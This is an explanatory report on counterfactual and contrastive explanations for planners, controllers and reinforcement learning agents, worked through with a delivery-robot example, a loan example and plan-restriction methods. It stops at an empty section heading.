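# Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making and Control

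## Explaining a prediction and explaining an action

Counterfactual and contrastive explanations are two ways to answer a person who asks why an automated system did what it did. A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" by giving the difference between what the system did and an alternative the person had in mind. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the system to do something else. Philosophers and psychologists studied both long before computer scientists did, and machine learning researchers have developed them mainly for single predictions, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. In sequential decision-making, a system acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation in which it takes the next. Warehouse robots and engine controllers work this way, and the people around them ask the same questions.

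A delivery robot can take two routes to a door, and each step costs 1. The short route takes 4 steps but crosses a wet patch where the robot has a 10% chance of slipping, and a slip costs an extra 20. Its expected cost is therefore 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 6. The long route takes 9 safe steps, so it costs 9. The robot takes the short route, and someone asks why it did not take the long one.

A contrastive answer is that the long route has an expected cost 3 higher, because its five extra steps add 5 and avoiding the wet patch saves only 2 on average. A counterfactual answer is that the robot would take the long route if the risk of slipping exceeded 25%, because 4 + 20p passes 9 when p passes 0.25. Someone checking the robot's judgement needs the contrastive answer, while a caretaker deciding whether to mop the floor gets more from the counterfactual one. Other counterfactuals also hold, such as that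 the robot would switch if a slip had a cost above 50, or if the long route took five steps.

### States, actions and policies

The standard mathematical form of the robot's problem is a Markov decision process, written (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states, where a state describes the situation at one moment, here the robot's position. A is the set of actions the system can take in a state, such as moving one square north. R is the set of rewards, which are numbers the system receives after its actions, and a cost is a negative reward. P is the transition function, which describes how actions change states, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) defines P as a function that gives a single next state. Modelling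 the wet patch requires the more general version, in which P gives a probability for each possible next state.

The discount factor sets how much later rewards count. From any moment on, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, and the system looks for the behaviour with the highest expected return. With γ = 1 the robot's two routes have expected returns of −6 and −9. With γ = 0.9, and the wet patch on the third step, the returns are about −5.1 and −6.1, and the slip risk at which the robot would change routes falls from 25% to about 17%. So even in this tiny example the correct counterfactual depends on a setting that nobody can see by looking at the corridor. (The example keeps γ = 1 from here on.)

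A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. A planner searches a domain model, which describes the possible actions, their effects and their costs, to find a sequence of actions or a whole policy. A controller, such as a thermostat, continually chooses actions based on measurements to keep a physical system in a desired state. Reinforcement learning produces a policy by letting an agent try actions and adjusting its behaviour according to the rewards. The resulting policy is usually stored in a neural network. A "decision system" is any planner, controller or learned policy whose actions someone wants explained.

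### Fact and foil

The person who asked about the long route had a particular alternative in mind, and the answer depends on that alternative. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". A cause can explain why the fact occurred rather than one foil, but not why it occurred rather than another. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than some other country. Similarly, a low battery might explain why the robot set off for the door instead of waiting, but it would not explain the choice of route.

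Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, holds that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought this literature into AI and lists the contrastive nature of explanation first among its findings. People mostly ask why when they expected something else. What they expected is the foil, and they often leave it unsaid. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed. It is a bad answer when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. The foil is harder to guess when the question is about a sequence of actions, because "the long route" can mean one different step or nine. However, Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, argue that people sometimes ask about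 a plain fact out of curiosity, with no foil.

Once the foil is known, David Lewis proposed, the answer should cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. For example, Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him. Lipton objected that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would not explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton therefore required an actual difference between the two cases, meaning a cause of the fact and the absence of anything corresponding in the case of the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) bases a formal account for AI systems on this Difference Condition. In one of its examples, an image classifier labels a picture as a crow. The answer to "why a crow rather than a magpie?" should cite the magpie's white colouring, not the beak and feathers,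 which magpies also have. Similarly, the robot's two routes both reach the door and are both wide enough, so the answer should cite only the five extra steps and the wet patch.

Miller also separates questions with an imaginary foil from questions that compare two real events, and calls the second type congruent. An example is "Why did the robot take the short route today, when it took the long one yesterday?" The answer is some difference between the two days, perhaps a wetter floor.

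Some writers call the foil "the counterfactual", which invites confusion, and Miller's survey avoids that usage. A foil is a different outcome, whereas a counterfactual, in the causal sense, is a different cause. In the robot's case, the long route is the foil and a slip risk above 25% is the counterfactual. The distinction is clear when there are many possible outcomes, but it blurs for classifiers with only two, as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out. If a lender can only approve or refuse, the foil of a refusal is always approval, and saying what would have led to approval seems to answer both questions. The robot also has only two options, but its two answers remain distinct because each route has consequences that an explainer can add up and compare, while a bare label has none.

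*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a working planner that gives contrastive answers. Its agent schedules hospital nurses and incurs a penalty for every rule it breaks. The penalty for understaffing a shift is 5 plus the number of missing nurses, so a night shift that needs three nurses but has only one adds a penalty of 7. When a user questions an assignment, the program examines what would have happened had the agent acted differently, and gives the resulting undesirable event as the reason for the assignment.

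### The counterfactual for a single prediction

Most later work on counterfactual explanation starts from a formulation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed for decisions about individuals in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They were writing about European data protection law and the dispute over whether it gives people a right to an explanation. They argued that people can understand a decision, contest it or work towards a better one without learning how the algorithm works inside. In their standard example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they had earned £45,000. In general, such an explanation gives the values that certain variables had, and other values that would have changed the score if every remaining variable had stayed the same. The condition that the remaining variables stay the same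 causes difficulties discussed later in this report.

To find the new values, Wachter and colleagues turn the training of a classifier around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the classifier's weights until its predictions fit. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the classifier, x is the person's actual data, x′ is the counterfactual and y′ is the desired output. The first term is large when the prediction for x′ is far from y′, and the second is the distance between x and x′. In practice one solves for x′ with a modest λ, raises λ, and repeats until the prediction is close enough to y′. The search can settle in a poor local minimum, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and suggest offering the different end points as alternative explanations.

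For the distance they recommend adding up the absolute changes in each feature, after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance between people's values for that feature and the median value. Dividing by the MAD makes a change of a given size count less in a feature that varies widely than in one that hardly varies.

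To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a lender computes a score as income/50,000 − debt/25,000 and approves at 0.5 or above. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The MAD is £10,000 for income and £3,000 for debt. Raising income to £45,000 brings the score to 0.5 at a distance of 15,000/10,000 = 1.5. Cutting the debt to £2,500 also brings it to 0.5, at a distance of 7,500/3,000 = 2.5. Any mixture of the two that just reaches 0.5 has a distance between these values. The closest counterfactual therefore changes only income, and the explanation is "with an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan".

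This example also shows the role of λ. At λ = 10 the minimum lies at an income of £32,500 and a score of 0.25, because moving closer to the target would add more to the distance term than it would take off the penalty for missing the target. At λ = 100 the minimum lies at £43,750, and at λ = 1,000 it lies at £44,875, with a score of 0.4975. The search approaches £45,000 from below but never reaches it, so a programmer who stops it slightly early will give the applicant a target that the lender would refuse.

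The choice of distance can greatly affect the explanation. If the lender's explanation used squared changes (again in MAD units) instead of absolute ones, the best answer would be an income of about £41,030 and a debt of about £8,010. Squaring favours many small changes over a single large one, which people find harder to understand. Wachter and colleagues found worse problems on real data. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search set race, a variable coded 0 or 1, to values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search proposed a grade-point average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. With the MAD-weighted distance,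 these impossible values disappeared and the students' grade-point averages stayed unchanged. One student's explanation was an exam score of 34.0 instead of 39.0.

For the two black students in the sample, the counterfactual raised the exam score and changed race to white, which is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. However, a counterfactual that does not change race does not show that race was irrelevant, because it reflects only one of the many dependencies between input and output.

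### What makes a counterfactual a good one

Inputs that change the prediction are easy to find, and there are usually very many of them, so researchers have listed the properties that a good counterfactual should have. The table gives the usual list for single predictions and shows one way an answer to the loan applicant could fail each one.

| Property | What it requires | A failure in the loan example |
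|---|---|---|
| Validity | The altered input gets the desired prediction | An income of £43,750, which scores 0.475 |
| Proximity | The altered input is close to the original | An income of £90,000, when half would do |
| Sparsity | Few features change | Changing income and debt together, when income alone suffices |
| Plausibility | The altered input resembles real data | A debt of minus £5,000 |
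| Actionability | Only features that the person can change do change, within possible limits | A different country of birth |
| Causal consistency | The changes respect how features affect each other | A higher income from a course paid for with borrowed money, with the debt left as it was |
| Recourse | The person gets a course of action that leads from the original to the altered input | "Earn £45,000", with no way of getting there |

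Many methods add terms to the loss for some of these properties. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, gives the example of a penalty on the difference x′ − x that encourages sparsity. These terms can conflict. The R package paper *counterfactuals* (2023) notes that an input close to the original tends to get a similar prediction, so favouring proximity makes validity harder to achieve. *NICE* (2021), whose method uses real cases from the data, reports a trade-off between sparsity and plausibility. Changing only one feature, but by a large amount, can produce a combination that hardly anyone has. The same paper treats sparsity as a special case of proximity in which distance is the number of changed features, regardless of the size of each change, so a pay rise of £1 counts the same as one of £15,000.

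Researchers have no agreed measure of plausibility. Some methods use the distance to the nearest real case. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to restore damaged examples from the data, because it should reconstruct unusual inputs badly. Gajcin and Dusparic compared the approaches and concluded that researchers have no common understanding of what a realistic input is. Image classifiers show why such a test is needed. Mathematically, a counterfactual is the same as an adversarial perturbation, a change to an image so slight that people can barely see it but large enough to make the classifier give another label. The changed image is valid and extremely close to the original, but it is useless as an explanation.

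The terms are also used inconsistently. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes plausibility as similar to what other authors call actionability, but a change can be plausible without being actionable. An income of £45,000 is plausible because many people earn it, yet this applicant may have no way of earning it. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) explains that staying close to the data helps to verify that the altered input could describe some person, whereas recourse has to be achievable for a specific person. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) adds that actionability depends on the individual's capabilities. Most methods only let the user mark certain features as fixed, which is a much weaker requirement, so a change labelled "actionable" may not be one the individual can make.

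Causal consistency is harder still, because it concerns the world outside the classifier. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a lawn sprinkler to explain the difference between observing a change and making one. Seeing that a sprinkler has been running for ten minutes tells you something about the season, whereas turning it on by hand doesn't, though it still makes the pavement slippery. When someone changes a variable, the change affects what the variable causes but not what usually causes it. If the loan applicant reaches an income of £45,000 by borrowing £5,000 for a training course, the debt rises to £15,000, the score comes to 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the lender refuses again. Approval would now require an income of £55,000.

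Wachter and colleagues knowingly left this out. They argued that an accurate causal model is difficult to build and to explain to a lay audience, and that a person who only wants to check the lender's records for mistakes does not need one. That argument is reasonable for checking and contesting decisions, but much weaker for their remaining purpose, helping people get a different result. Later methods have only partly filled the gap. Of the fourteen that Gajcin and Dusparic compare, all address validity and proximity, twelve address actionability in some form, five address recourse, and four address causality. Addressing causality usually requires a causal graph that someone has to draw by hand.

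### Explaining a system from its inputs and outputs

A method is model-agnostic if it uses only the inputs and outputs of the decision system. It can query the system any number of times, but it can't use the system's weights, its gradients (how the output responds to tiny changes in each input, computed from the weights) or its search tree. Writers often define the term more loosely, as independence from the type of system, and a method can meet this definition without meeting the stricter one. DiCE, for example, a widely used method that produces several different counterfactuals at once, works on any classifier with usable gradients. Saleem, Raza and Williams (2026), in *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation*, point out that this makes it less effective where the classifier has no gradients or its owner keeps them private. The method of Wachter and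 colleagues has a similar limitation, although the title of their article suggests otherwise. The person who receives the explanation never needs to open the black box, but whoever computes it does, because Wachter and colleagues used an optimiser that works with gradients.

The word "model" can also be misunderstood, since in machine learning it means the predictor to be explained, while in planning it means the domain model, the description of actions and their effects that the planner works from. A program that treats the planner as a black box but consults the domain model is therefore model-agnostic in the machine-learning sense and model-based in the planning sense. In this report, "model-agnostic" refers only to the decision system. "Policy" is ambiguous too. It can mean a rule that maps states to actions, but Merhout and Inclezan use it to mean a norm, such as a ban on understaffing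 a shift.

Querying the model is often enough to explain a single prediction. The growing-spheres method, as Gajcin and Dusparic describe it, generates inputs close to the original, classifies each one, and widens the search until one gets a different class. It then restores features to their original values, starting with those that changed least, so that fewer features differ. The method needs no data, but as a result nothing prevents it from proposing an unrealistic input.

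A modest amount of data helps with that. NICE starts from the nearest real case that received the other outcome. Suppose the lender's records contain an approved applicant who earned £48,000 and owed £9,000. Copying only that person's debt into the refused application gives a score of 0.24, and the lender still refuses. Copying only the income gives 0.56, and the lender approves. Two queries have produced the explanation "with an income of £48,000 you would have got the loan". It is valid, changes one feature and stays close to a real person. However, £48,000 is £3,000 more than necessary, because the method searches only near the case it started from.

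This takes little effort because the classifier accepts any combination of input values and answers at once, and its answer is all that has to be explained. Queries can therefore establish validity, and comparing two inputs is enough to measure proximity and sparsity. Records of past cases give some evidence of plausibility, and the user can list which features are fixed. Queries cannot establish causal consistency or recourse, because the lender's software does not show how a training course would affect someone's debts.

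Saleem and colleagues go further and treat the search itself as a Markov decision process. A state consists of the current feature values and the class that the classifier assigns to them. An action raises or lowers one feature by a fixed amount, and the agent earns 10 points for changing the class, minus penalties for the number of changed features and the distance travelled. On seven datasets, this agent found significantly more valid counterfactuals than an otherwise identical agent whose state left out the assigned class. The title of such work is easy to misread, because the reinforcement learning agent produces the explanation of a single prediction by an ordinary classifier.

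An explainer can try the same kind of querying on a robot. A policy maps a state to an action, much as a classifier maps an application to a label, and Gajcin and Dusparic accept that model-agnostic methods transfer easily to the choice of an action in one particular state. Suppose the robot measures how wet the floor is, so that its state includes the risk of slipping. The explainer can then submit a risk of 10%, 15%, 20% and so on, and see the first move change just above 25%. If the risk is instead a number in the planner's domain model, it isn't an input to the policy, so someone has to edit the domain model and run the planner again.

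These queries can't give the contrastive answer in either case. The policy outputs a move such as "turn left", which doesn't show that the long route costs 3 more. To get that figure, an explainer has to know what would happen over the next nine steps, which it must learn from a domain model, a simulator that can run the environment forward, or the decision system's own estimates of future reward.

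## What "why not" and "what if" mean when actions form a sequence

Someone who asks a robot "why didn't you take the long route?" doesn't specify what the robot would have done after the move it rejected, but the consequences of that move depend on those later actions.

### How the foil continues

Suppose the explainer makes the robot take one step along the long route and then lets it follow its own policy. The door is now eight steps away by the long route, but turning back has an expected cost of 7, one step to return plus 6 for the short route. The robot therefore turns back, and the whole trip costs 1 + 7 = 8. If the explainer instead keeps the robot on the long route all the way, the trip costs 9. The foil is worse than the fact by 2 in the first case and by 3 in the second, but the figure of 2 describes a trip on which the robot leaves the long route after one step.

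Holding the alternative for one more step changes the result again. After two steps, carrying on costs 7 and going back costs 2 + 6 = 8, so the robot continues to the door without being forced, at a total cost of 9. This assumes that the policy acts sensibly in states the robot doesn't normally visit. If a learned policy was trained on few such states, its behaviour after a forced move is weak evidence of whether the move was good.

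*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in a simulated warehouse. Two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to scan shelves and move two pallets, and the planner's best plan takes 20 units of time. In it, Tom drives up to a shelf that holds an undelivered pallet, scans the shelf and leaves without the pallet. A user asks why Tom doesn't pick it up. When Cashmore and colleagues forced that action and let the planner work out the rest, Tom loaded the pallet, put it straight back on the shelf and drove off as before, because robots can't scan while carrying a pallet and Tom had another shelf to scan. The new plan takes 23.5 units, with the extra 3.5 spent entirely on loading and unloading. This correctly answers the literal question, but the user wanted to see a plan in which carrying the pallet helps to get it delivered. Cashmore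 and colleagues suggest ruling out such continuations one at a time, or letting the user narrow the question. They doubt that any translation of the question into a planning problem can guarantee that the suggested action will matter to the goal.

Researchers have chosen different rules for the continuation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Alabdulkarim and Riedl in which the user proposes an action or a series of actions and the agent's own policy then takes over. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) turns the foil into a policy that follows the user's suggestion at first and then gradually returns to the learned policy. A single parameter sets how strongly this policy favours the suggested actions, and for the delivery robot, that parameter could decide whether the answer is 8 or 9. *TalkToAgent*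 (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the user hold an action over a chosen interval and also accepts vaguer foils, such as "more conservative" behaviour. In a plan, the foil may concern only order or timing, and Cashmore and colleagues include questions such as why one action comes before another.

The foil can also be a whole policy, in which case the comparison need not start from the present situation. Suppose the floor is dry on half of all deliveries, and the short route costs 4 on those days. The robot always takes the short route, at an average cost of 5. The average is 6.5 if the questioner means "take the long route whenever the floor is wet", and 9 if they mean "always take the long route". The same question now has four defensible answers, since the foil is worse by 2, 3, 1.5 or 4.

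*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) instead uses a foil policy to give a compact description of what the agent does. The person already knows the foil policy, so the explanation gives the agent's action only in the states where the two policies differ. Someone who knows the rule "always take the long route" would learn that the robot takes the other turning at the start, and that it turns back if it is only one step along the long route. The explanation gives no reason for these actions.

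The explainer has to work out from the context which of these foils is relevant. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, point out that nobody can go through every angle at which a self-driving car might have turned its steering wheel. They found little discussion in reinforcement learning of how to identify the relevant alternative.

### Does every why-question have a foil?

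The philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that every why-question is contrastive, meaning that it asks why one of a set of alternatives, usually supplied by context, is the case rather than the others. Questions about AI systems often fit this view. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (2021) examined a published bank of 43 questions about AI systems and counted 16 about what a system cannot do and why, and 9 about how it can give particular predictions. However, this count shows only that foils are common.

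Questions that mention no alternative, such as "why did the vehicle drive down road A?", are harder to answer. Merhout and Inclezan use the plain negation as the foil: the vehicle did not drive down road A. If the trip would then have taken longer, the explanation is that the vehicle chose road A to save time. This works only if someone specifies what the vehicle would have done instead. It could have driven down road B or road C, but it could also have stayed in the garage, and saving time doesn't explain why it chose road A over not driving at all. Cashmore and colleagues forbid the action and let the planner find a plan without it. This gives a definite foil, but the planner chose it, and the questioner may have had a different one in mind.

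For other questions, adding a foil doesn't change the answer. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes contrastive questions from "attributive" ones, which ask for the reasons behind an outcome. In its example, a rule-based program in a telephone network concludes from lost data packets that a port is congested. The attributive answer is a smallest set of rules and facts from which this conclusion follows. Van Fraassen could read the question as "why congested rather than not congested?", but the answer would be the same rules and facts. A foil would matter if an engineer asked why the program identified this port rather than its neighbour as congested, because some of those rules may apply equally to both.

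Questions about purpose are less clear. A visitor who asks why the robot is going down the corridor may be satisfied to hear that it is delivering a parcel, an answer that involves no other route or action. A defender of van Fraassen can reply that the visitor was wondering whether the robot was delivering, cleaning or patrolling. This is plausible, but only if the foil can be another goal instead of another action. An explainer that compared the costs of two routes would not answer the visitor's question.

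We can probably always construct a foil, so van Fraassen's view is defensible as philosophy. It is much weaker as a guide to design, because the foil we construct may not be the one that puzzled the person. When the context doesn't show which foil the person has in mind, an explainer can ask or give an attributive answer.

### What could have been different

Counterfactual explanations raise a similar difficulty. For a single prediction, they can only describe how a different input would change the prediction. Gajcin and Dusparic argue that this is too narrow for explaining an agent's behavior. They list five things that could have been different (state features, goal, objective, event and expectation) and three things to explain (an action, a plan and a policy). The table applies their scheme to the delivery robot.

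| What is different | Action: the first move | Plan: the route for this delivery | Policy: the rule for all deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| State features: the robot's sensor gives a slip risk of 30% | The turning to the long route | The long route | No change, unless the risk was also this high in training |
| Goal: the robot must first fetch a parcel from the lobby behind it | A turn back | To the lobby, then to the door | Always to the lobby first |
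| Objective: a slip costs 60 instead of 20 | The turning to the long route | The long route | Five-step detours around any similar patch |
| Event: a trolley blocks the short route halfway | No change, unless the robot can already see the trolley | Forward, back again, then the long route | No change, unless trolleys often blocked the way in training |
| Expectation: the building bans robots from wet floors | The turning to the long route | The long route | Off wet floors wherever there is a way round |

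Gajcin and Dusparic take most of their own examples from driving. A passenger in a driverless taxi wonders why it is taking a longer route. The taxi is going to pick up someone else, and would have gone directly if its goal had been to deliver this passenger first. A car that hits the vehicle ahead would have slowed down if its objective had favoured safety over speed. Another car makes a detour because of an unexpected event, a blocked road. Expectations are social rules, from laws to manners. Dazeley and colleagues give the example of keeping out of a doctor's way in an emergency ward.

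Gajcin and Dusparic think a passenger is unlikely to ask about a small change in steering angle but may well ask about the route. The 2018 work on expected consequences gives this some support, since its 82 participants tended to prefer explanations of policies to explanations of single actions. But most methods are still in the top left cell of the table. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes them as generating a similar state in which the agent would take a different action, and adds that researchers have applied them only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

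The five rows are not causes in the same sense. Gajcin and Dusparic took them from Dazeley and colleagues, who had adapted a psychological model of how people explain one another's behaviour. In the adapted model, the causes form a chain. The agent's perceptions and others' expectations of it affect its "disposition", or current internal priorities, which Gajcin and Dusparic call its objective. The disposition affects the goal, the goal leads to the action, and the action leads to the outcome. Events can also produce an outcome directly, as when a wheel slips. Gajcin and Dusparic deliberately set these links aside and consider each cause separately.

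The links matter because posing a counterfactual means changing one thing and specifying what happens to the rest. Merhout and Inclezan's nurse-scheduling agent is expected to give each nurse two consecutive days off. This expectation enters the agent's calculation as a penalty of 3 points, lower than the penalty for understaffing because split days off do not threaten the running of the hospital. "Had the hospital not expected this" and "had the penalty been zero" describe the same change at two points in the chain, so one cannot remove the expectation and keep the penalty. Events overlap with state features in a similar way. A trolley in the corridor affects the robot's choice only once the robot perceives it, whereas an unforeseen slip affects the cost of the trip but not the choice that led to it.

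If engineers train a policy with one fixed reward, the reward shapes the network during training but plays no part when the robot later picks a turning. An explainer can test a different state by querying the same policy again, but testing a different reward requires training another policy, and two training runs with the same reward may produce policies that disagree. "Had it preferred safety" then describes a different decision system, unless the agent takes its priorities as an input. Dazeley and colleagues similarly argue that without a model of its environment, an agent learns a habit more than a goal, and that if it has only one goal, there is little to explain about why it chose that one.

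A policy already gives an action for every state, so a change of state cannot by itself change the policy, and the policy column's entries for state features and events make sense only as statements about training. The table's list of causes is also incomplete. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) considers changes to a planning problem's initial state, its goals and the structure of its actions, but the table has no row for changes to the structure of actions. If the slip risk is a number in the planner's domain model, though, the robot's simplest counterfactual is a change in what an action does.

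### Three questions that sound alike

Every cell in the table concerns what the robot would have done. "What if?" can also be a question about consequences, either in general or on one particular occasion. Applied to the two routes, the possible questions are:

- In which state would the robot have taken the long route? In one where the slip risk is above 25%.
- What would follow if it took the long route? An expected cost of 9 instead of 6.
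- What would have happened on this delivery if it had taken the long route? That depends on whether the robot slipped.

If the robot slipped, the delivery cost 24, and the long route would have cost 15 less. If it did not slip, the delivery cost 4, and the long route would have cost 5 more. Over many deliveries, the short route costs an average of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15 = 3 less than the long route, which is why the robot chose it. The decision was good even if the robot slipped on a particular delivery, though someone who has just watched it slip may conclude otherwise.

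The questions also require different information. Querying the policy is enough to answer only the question about states, but the other two require some knowledge of the environment. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, examine what else the question about a particular occasion requires. In their example, a player who passed the ball asks what would have happened if they had shot instead. If the player adds that no goal followed the pass, Schulte and Poupart call the question a hindsight query, because it takes the observed outcome into account.

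Schulte and Poupart show that an agent that learns by acting in its environment can answer the shorter question from conditional probabilities, meaning how often each result followed each action in a given situation. This works because the agent knows what led it to act as it did. A coach who learns by watching may lack this knowledge. For example, an injured player may shoot less often and also miss more often, so a coach who can't see the injury will misjudge the effect of shooting. Someone explaining another person's system from its logs alone may have the same problem. The hindsight query needs a causal model even when the agent learns from its own experience.

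The long route is easy to evaluate in hindsight because nothing on it depends on chance. Suppose instead that the robot can cross the wet patch on the left or on the right, with a 10% risk of slipping on either side. It crosses on the left and slips. If the cause was a wheel fault that occurs on one delivery in ten, the robot would have slipped on the right too, and the trip would still have cost 24. If slips on the two sides are independent, crossing on the right would have had an expected cost of 6. The transition function gives 10% for each side in both cases, so an explainer can't use it to determine which answer is correct. An explainer can use a structural causal model to do this, because the model represents the hidden causes as well as the probabilities.

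### Past and future

Hindsight questions are about how the past could have gone. Psychologists call thoughts about this "counterfactual" and thoughts about how the future could go "prefactual". In an example from *A Review of Functions of Speculative Thinking*, a person who has missed a train may think counterfactually that they would have caught it without the traffic jam, or prefactually that they will catch it next time if they leave earlier. *Improving Physical Task Performance with Counterfactual and Prefactual Thinking* describes a prefactual as a conditional link between a future action and its outcome.

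The distinction between what would have happened and what will happen hardly matters for a single prediction. "Had you earned £45,000, the lender would have approved the loan" and "if you earn £45,000, the lender will approve the loan" are both based on the classifier's output for the same altered application. One can be true and the other false only if the lender changes its rule, or the applicant's other circumstances change, before the next application. Gajcin and Dusparic call the difference purely semantic in supervised learning, where people use the two forms interchangeably.

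In a sequence, looking back and looking forward start from different states. Suppose the robot has just slipped on its third step and is now one step from the door. Taking the long route from the start would have saved 15. Switching to it now would take twelve more steps and another crossing of the wet patch, instead of one step. On the next delivery, with the floor in the same condition, the long route again has an expected cost 3 higher. The statement about the past is therefore true, but it would be bad advice both now and on the next delivery.

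Counterfactuals and prefactuals also differ in how they handle chance. A counterfactual goes back to an earlier state and keeps the chance events that occurred, while a prefactual has to allow for events that have not happened yet. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) handles the two cases with separate backward and forward searches. These produce "even if" statements, which name changes that would not alter the outcome. A farmer might learn that more fertiliser in past weeks would not have raised the yield, or that more in the coming days will not raise it. The backward search can also vary the weather, which the farmer could not have controlled. Gajcin and colleagues assume that the explainer knows all the chance events of the period in question. That is reasonable for daily rainfall but less so for robots, few of which record why a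 wheel lost its grip.

Gajcin and Dusparic suggest using counterfactuals to find mistakes in an agent's past path and prefactuals to guide it out of a bad situation. People also seem to treat the two differently. *Improving the past and the future*, by Ferrante, Girotto and colleagues, reports experiments in which participants who had failed a task imagined a better past by changing things outside their control, such as the time allowed. When they thought about the next attempt, they changed things they could control, such as how hard they concentrated.

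## Planners and predictive controllers: solving again with the alternative imposed

An engineer can answer a "why not?" question about a plan by imposing the alternative as a constraint and solving the problem again. To find out why the delivery robot crosses the wet patch, the engineer forbids the crossing in the domain model, runs the planner, and compares the new plan with the old one. The same procedure works for controllers that optimise over a short horizon, and their solvers also compute how strongly each limit affects the objective.

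### From a question to a second plan

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) develop this method using the simulated warehouse in which the robots Tom and Jerry move two pallets. The user chooses a question from a menu and fills in the details, for example "why does the plan not include Tom loading pallet 2 at shelf 6?" The question implies a constraint φ, in this case that Tom loads pallet 2 at shelf 6 at some point. A program then edits the domain model Π to produce a restricted model, written Π × φ. Every plan for Π × φ must satisfy φ and also be a plan for Π.

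The domain model is written in PDDL2.1, a standard planning language in which each action has a duration, conditions that must hold, and effects that make facts true or false. To force an action into the plan, the program creates a new fact, such as "Tom has loaded pallet 2 at shelf 6", and adds it to both the action's effects and the goal. No planner can then reach the goal without performing the action. To forbid an action, the program adds a fact that is true at the start, makes the action delete it, and requires it in the goal. To restrict an action to a certain period, the program adds a fact that holds only during that period and makes it a condition of the action.

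Replacing one action with another at a particular moment takes more work. The program keeps the plan up to that moment, computes the effects of the suggested action, and uses the resulting state as the initial state of a new problem. Other actions may still be under way. In Cashmore and colleagues' example, Jerry is driving to shelf 4 when Tom starts loading, so the new problem includes Jerry's arrival about 3 time units later.

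The original planner then solves the restricted problem, and a separate program checks that the new plan is valid in the original domain model. Without this check, a user who trusts the original model would have no reason to accept a plan made with an edited one. The interface shows the two plans side by side with their costs, and colours each action to show whether it is new, missing, rescheduled or unchanged. The user can then ask about either plan, and each new question can add to the constraints from earlier ones.

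When Tom has to load pallet 2, the plan takes 23.5 time units instead of 20. Tom now delivers that pallet, but Jerry, who is bringing pallet 1 to shelf 6, waits at shelf 5 from about time 8 to time 19 while Tom returns to shelf 6, loads and drives away. That wait is the reason Tom doesn't deliver the pallet in the original plan. The interface doesn't show this reason, so the user has to find it by reading two lists of actions. When Krarup and colleagues tried the system on volunteers, some asked for this missing step, including one who wanted "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

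Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025) automate part of that step in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*. Their program records each plan's cost, expected duration and number of tasks, infers which plan is faster, has fewer tasks or has a lower cost, and writes a text that focuses on the differences. The user learns, for example, that the first plan is faster, but still not that the wait at shelf 5 makes it faster.

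A plan can also satisfy the constraint and still miss the user's point, as when the delivery robot takes one step along the long route and turns back. Krarup and colleagues tried to exclude plans in which the suggested action serves no purpose. In one example, a user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4 to receive a pallet. The ordinary method gives a plan of 23 time units in which Tom prepares the shelf but nobody uses it. A stricter version marks every fact that the suggested action makes true, marks the effects of later actions that depend on marked facts, and requires at least one achieved goal to be marked.

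The stricter plan takes 29 units. It contains a chain from the prepared shelf to a delivered pallet, but only because Tom puts pallet 1 down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again. The plan would still be valid if the preparation, the unloading and the reloading were all removed, so the suggested action is still pointless. Krarup and colleagues leave to future work a test that would exclude such detours.

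### Which questions people ask about plans

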